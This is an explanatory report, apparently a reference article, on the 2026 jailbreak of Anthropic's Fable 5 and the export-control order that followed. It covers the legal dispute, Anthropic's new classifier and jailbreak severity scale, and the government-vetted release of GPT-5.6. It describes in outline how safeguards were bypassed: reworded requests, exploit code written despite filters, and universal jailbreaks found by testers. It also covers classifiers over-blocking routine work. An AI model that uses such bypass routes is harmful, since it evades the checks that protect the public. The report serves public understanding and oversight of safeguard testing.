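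Semafor also reported that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. On June 12 it described the results as a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. On June 30, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, it reported that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including its small and cheap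 Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

The exploit code is the weakest part of Anthropic's account. The company did not mention it on June 12, and on June 30 it still called the whole episode "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Yet in early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5 should and should not do, which included exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities that the filters should block. By that standard, the safeguards failed at least once, even if an attacker could have got the same code from a cheaper model.

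Moussouris agreed with Anthropic on the substance and went further, arguing that the requests had worked because they were defensive and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing software. In a remark published by Luta Security, she said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, which makes her opinion valuable but hard to check. Anthropic had chosen her, though she also sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. Although her politics have no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, relays an unnamed source's claim that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her had made things worse.

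Other specialists had not seen the report but doubted that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous, and many signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model in a demonstration to "completely ransomware a machine".

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, also examined the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and improved versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is fair, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the department to act, though strong safeguards can still have flaws.

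On this evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the finding gave attackers very little. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and the government published no rebuttal. But nobody could know on June 12 whether the same approach would also work for harder tasks. A filter that blocks a request in one wording but allows it in another might also allow a reworded request for help breaking into a bank. That risk was a good reason to test the model urgently, and perhaps to pause it for a few days, but a weaker reason for an order with no end date and no explanation.

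Some critics suspected other motives. Senator Mark Warner said the administration had often been willing to weaken export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", CyberScoop reported. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI independently verified the figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not include that claim.

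The figure applies to only one technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If exactly 99% of attempts failed and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic therefore also watches for patterns of misuse, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate.

Anthropic acknowledged that with the new classifier, the model would wrongly block more requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase. As a precaution, the company's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It had already made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, and it believes the June jailbreak got into the margin without reaching the dangerous behavior beyond it.

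Moussouris had predicted this trade-off when she wrote that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. After the model returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". The Resilient Cyber article gives a first-hand example. Its author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and the classifier stopped the request and handed it to Opus 4.8.

When a user's repair request triggers the new classifier, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests, so people blocked from using Fable 5 in this way can probably still get the information.

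Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
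- It will send the government its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this extends cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier. Anthropic also opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and promised to monitor the main channels for these reports around the clock. It attached no penalties to its commitments, but the government hardly needed any, because Lutnick had shown that he could shut the models down in an afternoon and the right he reserved on June 26 meant he might do so again.

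### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

There was no common severity score, so in early July Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates findings on five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below it.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. But if the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the assessor rates it CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

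Assessors cannot lower the provisional level, but they may raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because the developer has no prospect of a fix or the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a database attack that any beginner's tutorial explains is rated CJS-0.

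Anthropic also uses Log4Shell, a flaw in very common logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how a score can change over time. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anybody else would have given attackers something extremely valuable, but a model that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

Applied to the June finding, the four axes come out roughly as follows:

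| Axis | What it measures | The June finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | Above the minimum, since it revealed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Mixed: simple to ask, but with several manual steps afterwards |
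| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Disputable on June 12, when the report was confidential but the idea was simple; very high once the press had described it |

On Anthropic's evidence, the assessor stops at the first row and the finding is CJS-0. But if an official decides that the exploit code would have helped a novice a little and gives capability gain the lowest score above zero, the other three axes also count, and discoverability gets the maximum score once the technique is public. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore raise the finding by more than one level. The draft is also somewhat unclear on whether an assessor who has stopped at zero may still use the discretion to raise a score. This matters for the June case because Moussouris's argument that nobody could properly fix the behavior is close to one of the grounds for raising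 a score.

The CJS would still have improved the conversation on June 12. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, which concerns breadth, while officials worried about what it unlocked, which is capability gain. With the CJS, each side would have had to say which axis it meant, and somebody would have had to run the same task on other models before reaching a conclusion. Anthropic had done some of that testing by that evening, and a government laboratory could have repeated it.

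A rating scale would not have settled whose score counts. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will have the same credibility problem as software makers rating their own flaws, and prefers an independent standards group. So far, the industry has done this work itself. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a rating system that also considers capability gains, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

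The scale also leaves out facts that might matter more than the jailbreak technique itself. None of its four axes measures whether anyone is exploiting a jailbreak. If a Chinese-linked group really had been using the June jailbreak, that would have been the strongest argument for acting fast. The axes also don't measure what the jailbroken model can reach, though the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against one that answers customers' questions. For years, US agencies relied mainly on a similarly narrow severity score to decide how quickly to patch software flaws. That score came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, on which Anthropic modeled its scale. The federal cybersecurity agency has since replaced that policy with a method that takes more of the circumstances into account.

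Because capability gain is measured against existing tools, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 earns a lower score as other companies' models improve, even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it. This makes the score more useful for judging whether withdrawing one model would help than for measuring how much danger the public is in.

No level on Anthropic's scale triggers a government restriction. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, but that promise binds only Anthropic. While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS, a security think tank, proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and grade it themselves. Anthropic's scale lacks one of CNAS's four criteria, which is whether the technique works only in a single exchange or also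 while a model carries out a long task on its own. The government would then base its response on the grade. It could ask for a patch, limit access to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. CNAS does not specify which grade would justify which response.

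## Whether export control law covers access to an AI model

Lutnick based his June 12 letter on two provisions of export control law. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and the other is meant to keep American products away from certain countries' military intelligence services. Neither mentions AI models, and for years the Commerce Department had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export. No court ruled on whether the law covers access to a model before Lutnick dropped the license requirement, so the arguments come from law firms, academics, members of Congress and one lawsuit that ended early.

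### What the two provisions require

The first provision is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which FindLaw reproduces in full. Under the section, the president has to set up regular meetings of several departments to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The departments must draw on public and classified information, consider how far other countries have developed the technologies and how controls would affect American research, and give the public a chance to comment. The commerce secretary then sets controls on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning technology identified through that process. He can publish a regulation or impose "interim controls", for example by informing a person that an export needs a license, which is what an is-informed letter does.

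Under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, BIS may tell a company, without such preliminary steps, that it needs a license for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military-intelligence end use or end user. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and a group of embargoed countries that includes Iran and North Korea.

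The section covers an export if either the end user or the end use qualifies. The end user has to be an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies come under a different section. The end use has to involve developing, operating, repairing or doing similar work on items on US lists of military goods, in support of such an organization. The section would have applied to GRU officers who wanted to use Fable 5 to break into a bank, even if their tools were on none of those lists. It would not have applied to a criminal gang with no link to military intelligence.

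Section 4817 is not limited to particular countries, but it depends on the identification process. Section 744.22(b) does not require that process and applies to any item under Commerce's jurisdiction, but only on the basis of risk from particular countries. Lutnick's order applied worldwide, and nobody has pointed to a process that identified the two Claude models beforehand. He therefore had to overcome the main limit of at least one provision.

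### Treating a model as controlled technology

In export law, "technology" is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Drawings for a missile fin are technology because a factory needs them to make the fin. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter named no item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to develop, produce or use. The firm adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and almost certainly does not refer to AI models.

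In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible". He did not think the same of the Pentagon's designation. He thinks whether export control law covers access to an AI model depends on which of three things the Commerce Department meant to control.

| What Commerce might control | Who receives it | Main difficulty |
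|---|---|---|
| The weights | Some Anthropic employees | Ordinary users never get them, so the control would not reach the public |
| Particular answers, such as attack code | The user who asked | Most answers have nothing to do with any controlled item |
| Use of the running model | Every user | Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside export control |

The weights are the easiest to fit into the law, and the government had already tried to control them through a published rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have added model weights to the control list and capped chip exports to individual countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. In June 2026, therefore, Commerce was trying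 to control something broader than the weights while enforcing no control-list entry that covered even the weights.

A control on the weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein thought this could backfire because some of those employees might be the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

His argument about answers is more useful to the government. Export rules cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes working attack code, the code might count as information necessary to develop such tools, and the user has plainly received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick did not mention answers in his letter and applied the license requirement to the two models themselves. The models also had not yet produced the answers that worried officials.

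The argument would be a good basis for an order to block certain kinds of answers, but Anthropic's filters were already supposed to do that. Rozenshtein notes that to justify cutting off the whole model, Commerce would have to show that the filters were inadequate, and Anthropic disputed that they were.

Critics also complained that no entry on the control list fits a chatbot. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the order, argued that no export classification covers access to models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The government has a fairly good answer, which is that Section 744.22(b) applies to "any item subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, whether or not it is on the list. Is-informed letters would also be much less useful if they could cover only listed items.

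The deemed export rule, which applies to foreigners inside the United States, does not cover finished programs in object code. To restrict a foreign engineer's access to Fable 5 in Ohio, Commerce therefore has to show that the model is technology or source code, not merely software.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations. Commerce could reply that Fable 5's many users could use the software but never received a copy. That reply would conflict with Commerce's main claim that using the model amounts to receiving it. Mythos 5 could not have qualified for the exclusion because only vetted organizations had access to it.

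### Treating remote use as an export

When a lawyer in Toronto asks Claude to summarize a lease, the request and reply travel over the internet, but the model stays on its server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry rely on these opinions, and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026.

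BIS had also explained what counts as a "release" of technology, the act that makes something a deemed export. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Claude user does not see the weights or the source code.

Commerce could reply that an advisory opinion is not a regulation and that an agency may change its position. The bureau wrote those opinions about software that could not produce an exploit on request. A sudden change would be hard on companies that had planned around the old position, but Anthropic did receive a letter notifying it of the new one.

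Harvard Law Review anticipates a more technical reply based on distillation, in which someone trains their own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If asking enough questions can transfer much of a model's ability, the distinction between using the model and obtaining it begins to look artificial.

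The journal answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can reconstruct something like the source code from it with slow, difficult work. So something is not a release merely because extraction is possible. Distillation is also a better reason to restrict customers who send millions of requests than to cut off one programmer in Vancouver.

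Congress was already working on a bill about remote access, the House's *Remote Access Security Act*. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from a location other than the item's, if the commerce secretary determines that this use could pose a serious risk. The bill adds remote access as a separate category alongside exports, reexports and transfers throughout the 2018 Act. If those terms already covered remote use, most of the additions would be unnecessary.

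Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House in the January debate that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). He called this a major loophole through which the Chinese Communist Party could use American technology in the cloud. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House passed the bill that day by 369 votes to 22 and lists it as pending in the Senate Banking Committee.

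Five months later, Commerce acted as if it already had the power Lawler wanted to give it. The government still has some grounds to argue that the bill does not show Commerce lacked that power. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, and Congress sometimes passes a law to remove a doubt. The members were also thinking mostly of Chinese companies renting time on advanced chips in foreign data centers. Courts generally give little weight to what one house of Congress believes about an older statute. Even so, the bill's supporters in both parties thought there was a gap, which is awkward for Commerce.

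Passing the bill would settle only part of the dispute. The bill covers remote access to items already under Commerce's jurisdiction, so someone would still have to decide whether a model is such an item. It would also require Commerce to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations on remote access, but that requirement does not mention private letters.

Other powers come closer to covering a service. The 2018 Act also lets the government control what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services, and BIS issued rules on this in January 2021. An American company that knowingly worked for the GRU might break those rules without exporting anything, but Lutnick's letter was about exports of the models. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, as Harvard Law Review notes. Those sanctions rest on a different statute, the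 International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the government from restricting "informational materials".

Section 4817 also contains that bar, although the journal says the export regulations lack it. The secretary may not use the section to control technology described in the emergency powers law's exceptions. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. Commerce could respond that the sanctions exemption covers material that already exists, such as a finished book, and that Claude writes its answer only after the customer asks.

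### Turning a list of countries into a worldwide rule

The phrase "wherever located" in section 744.22 refers to the intelligence service, so it is not a basis for a worldwide requirement. The section covers an office of China's military intelligence bureau in Singapore, but not an unrelated business there.

Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supported part of Lutnick's finding, since the models' reported hacking abilities could interest any military intelligence service. The firm found no precedent for using that risk to justify a license requirement for every foreign person in every country. Lutnick also did not specify in his letter which military-intelligence uses he meant.

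The mismatch would also have affected license applications. Under section 744.22, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a customer suspected of supplying the GRU, but the section as written would also have applied it to a Canadian hospital that wanted to use Fable 5 to schedule its nurses.

Diversion is the government's best argument here. The regulation covers an unacceptable risk of diversion as well as direct sales, and an AI account is very easy to divert. A Chinese officer could use a front company and a server in Frankfurt and look like a German customer to Anthropic, so closing every account in the listed countries would not stop that officer. A narrower order was also harder to enforce because Anthropic could not check nationality.

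But the regulation refers to "specific exports", and a restriction on every transaction with every foreigner hardly seems specific. Section 4817 also requires the secretary to consider the likely end users and existing lists of restricted countries. Congress set a general policy in the U.S. Code that national security controls should be "tailored" to core technologies that could pose a serious threat. Both provisions leave the secretary considerable discretion, especially the policy statement. Still, the June 12 letter treated Canada and China alike and gave no sign that anyone had considered the difference between them.

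Lutnick's letter of June 26 was easier to defend because he made a judgment about particular customers by exempting named organizations, as section 744.22(b) seems to call for. But the department kept its broader theory. In the passage Axios published, it still described what those organizations would receive as an export or transfer of "the Claude Mythos 5 Model".

### The missing interagency review

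On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains the letter, which Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin signed. They wanted to know:

- which legal authorities Lutnick was relying on, and whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technology;
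- what facts supported the finding about military intelligence, and who had done the technical tests;
- whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them against the same standard;
- when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether they showed it the evidence and let it fix the problem;
- by what criteria, how soon and by whose decision access could return;
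- whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters, and whether a general rule would follow.

The members asked for a reply by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting. They mistakenly cited section 4817(b)(2)(B) for the notice process. That paragraph contains only the duty to consider country lists and end users, and the public comment requirement is in subsection (a). Under paragraph (b)(2)(A), the secretary sets the level of control, including any license requirement, in coordination with the secretaries of defense and state.

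Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5 on the day of the members' deadline, but he did not answer their questions about standards or evidence in his letter to Anthropic. In mid-July, members of another House committee were still asking about some of the same points.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, took questions about the order at a budget hearing of the Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said the order had not gone through an interagency review and, in his view, did not have to. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

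Kessler is right about section 744.22(b), which lets BIS notify a company individually and requires no consultation. His answer is much harder to reconcile with section 4817, which lets the secretary impose interim controls only on technology that the interagency process has identified. In *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), Akin Gump read the new law as effectively requiring an interagency process in regular order. Commerce began that way, publishing a notice in November 2018 that asked the public how to identify emerging technologies in 14 categories, including quantum computing (Ambrose 2018).

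The law is more naturally read as letting an interim control fill the time between identifying a technology and finishing a permanent regulation. Commerce could argue that an interim control is useful only if it can come before identification, because an emergency leaves no time for a comment period. That would be a sensible way to design a law, but it would make the words "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" pointless in this one.

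Kessler declined to confirm that Amazon's Andy Jassy had warned the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the work belonged to CAISI, another part of the department, and did not describe the results.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy in private letters to individual companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He said the current path was the voluntary framework in the president's June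 executive order. If companies did not follow it, he added, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He evidently thought the government could use the legal theory behind the June directive again.

### What a court can review

A company that disagrees with a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act requires agencies to seek public comment on new rules and lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or unexplained. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export control work from those requirements. Judge Lin could therefore use the Act to strike down the Pentagon's section 3252 designation as arbitrary, but a judge hearing a challenge to the June directive could not have done so.

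The exemption is much older than the dispute over AI. Congress also put it in the 1979 export control law, but said it wanted public comment on new controls where practicable, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took up the subject in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991).

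Courts can still hear some challenges. When Micei International contested an export sanction imposed by the Commerce Department, an appeals court held that the case belonged in a district court. A company can also argue that an agency has exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Because of the exemption, this is the main statutory argument left, and it is hard to win.

Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States* summarizes a case that shows how hard it can be to challenge the government's reading of export control law in court. Defense Distributed wanted to publish design files for guns online, and the State Department treated this as an export under the separate rules for military goods. The company argued that the department had exceeded its authority. The court refused to block the rule because the company had not shown that the department acted without any "colorable basis", meaning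 an arguable reading of the law.

By that standard, the June directive might well have survived. Rozenshtein's view that the framework was plausible on its face is close to calling it colorable. But Defense Distributed wanted to give away files that anyone in the world could download and keep, while Anthropic's customers received no copy of the model. A judge could therefore accept the earlier decision and still find that Commerce had gone too far.

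Constitutional claims also remain, because a statutory exemption does not remove constitutional rights. Due process is one possibility, since Anthropic received only verbal evidence before the June order. Under the D.C. Circuit's Hesai decision, the government would have had to show a specific need to act urgently. It could have pointed to the danger of a live jailbreak, a better claim of urgency than the Pentagon had.

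Freedom of speech is a less certain basis for a challenge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish Snuffle, an encryption program. Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* that a district court agreed software can be speech, but the Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, which gives instructions to a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and left no binding precedent. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, and text that people write with the model's help, but not its weights.

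They think courts would probably accept a government approval system for models, even one that restricts access through an API, because a proper system would give developers enough safeguards against unfair decisions. They also expect that Congress would have to pass a new law first. The June directive had no new law behind it and lacked most of those safeguards, so their argument for an approval system does little to support the directive.

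Anthropic could also have claimed that the order was retaliation for its public criticism, as it did successfully before Judge Lin. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. He also quoted Hegseth's response to the order, that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. But the order followed a specific warning from one of Anthropic's investors, and Lutnick lifted it within three weeks. Hegseth's remark shows that he was pleased, but not why Lutnick signed the letter.

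### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington. Anthropic did not join the case. When The Next Web asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" (*Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

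Legion said it had a contract to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that misses several weeks of AI progress cannot catch up. It asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime. In the complaint, Legion also responded to the obvious defense that Anthropic, not the government, had cut it off. It said Anthropic had only obeyed a command backed by the threat of penalties.

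MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists claims under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption would have been an obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim. The most promising claim was that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, since it directly raised the questions about remote use and the identification process.

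The court never ruled on them. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the suit once international access was restored. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that the case "was never just about Legion" and that any company building on American AI could face the same disruption. The next customer or developer to receive such an order will have to make the whole argument again, with no ruling from this case to rely on.

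## The limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

On June 26, 2026, the day Lutnick let selected organizations back onto Mythos 5, OpenAI released its newest models, the GPT-5.6 family, to about 20 companies. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit the initial release, and the government reviewed the customers' names before they got access. Everyone else got access on July 9. Officials have not published an order or named a law that required OpenAI to wait. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

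### An earlier objection over Mythos

Officials had previously tried to persuade Anthropic not to expand access to the first Mythos model, which the company was sharing only with selected organizations. In April, they told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan to give roughly 70 companies and organizations access, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

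According to the Wall Street Journal, officials objected partly out of self-interest, fearing that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use of Mythos. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and called its talks with the government "collaborative". Officials could also have objected on security grounds, because a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Nobody published the objection, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

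By June the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations for Mythos, so officials had some experience vetting a developer's customers before they vetted OpenAI's.

### The previews, the request and Lutnick's call

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. It had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to around 20 customers.

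The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to limit the launch while the administration built the review framework that Trump had ordered on June 2. Altman told OpenAI's staff about the request on Wednesday, June 24.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke to Altman the same day, seeking further approvals for a launch that two White House offices had already asked OpenAI to cut down. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a report that he called after OpenAI had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, and warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. A source gave Axios a milder version, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

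The same source said the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results bear this out for Sol, the largest of the three models in the family. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets from reaching a flaw in a program to running its own code there. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) come from tests with reduced safeguards:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who could use it on June 26 |
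|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | Organizations on Lutnick's list |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | About 20 companies |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.9% | About 20 companies |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | The public |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.2% | About 20 companies |

The security concern was a weak reason to delay Luna. Luna was much worse than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released, at the tasks that raised the concern, but the public had to wait as long for it as for the rest of the GPT-5.6 family. Officials may have asked for this, or OpenAI may have preferred to release the models together.

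Officials had also shown little concern that week about another strong OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is designed for security work and was updated on June 22. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the model rivaled Mythos but met far less political pushback than Anthropic had. Its audience may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI presented the update as part of its work with cybersecurity companies and researchers.

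### How customers got approval

In a June 25 memo reported by The Information, Altman wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" until the preview ended. The next day, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the first users in softer terms, as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

At a briefing that day, OpenAI's executives said the company had sent the government a list of proposed customers and got feedback on it, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, an article originally from WIRED. The executives could not share how the White House decided on the names.

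Approved customers used the models through OpenAI's API or its coding tool, Codex. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they could also use Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon, whose researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, was therefore helping to distribute a rival to it. OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners. It evidently expected officials to approve specific foreign companies, two weeks after Lutnick had barred all foreigners from Fable 5.

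Neither OpenAI nor the White House has explained which office had the final say on approvals, what counted against a customer, or whether a company could answer an objection. It is also not known whether officials rejected anyone. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes a post from around the time of the general release in which Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot company T3 Chat, wrote that his team had at some point lost access to GPT-5.6. The loss of access may have been unrelated to the government's list.

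### What the testers found

Much of the testing had begun before the preview. Four private firms started attacking the safeguards on June 3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the models. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At first, the best jailbreak it found got the model to solve 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the safeguards running. After further fixes, the model solved none of the tasks with that jailbreak.

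During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examined the models. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The company had also planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the general release.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which had jailbroken Fable 5, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. The institute had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and access to the monitoring system's reasoning. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

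The general release of GPT-5.6 seems inconsistent with the treatment of Fable 5. Fable 5 went offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow, while GPT-5.6 was released even though British government testers had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks. American officials may have cared more about how quickly a developer fixes a problem than about whether anyone can find one, or they may have given the British results little weight. Without a published standard, nobody outside the talks can tell which explanation is right.

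On the day of the general release, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials. Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman did not specify them. The changes could have been to the safeguards, the customer list or the timetable, so it's impossible to judge how much the delay improved safety.

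### Why a request was enough

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 and received the June directive the same afternoon. Lutnick, who signed that directive, was now telling Altman to get more sign-offs. No published account describes Lutnick or anyone else threatening OpenAI with a similar directive, but Altman would have known that one was possible.

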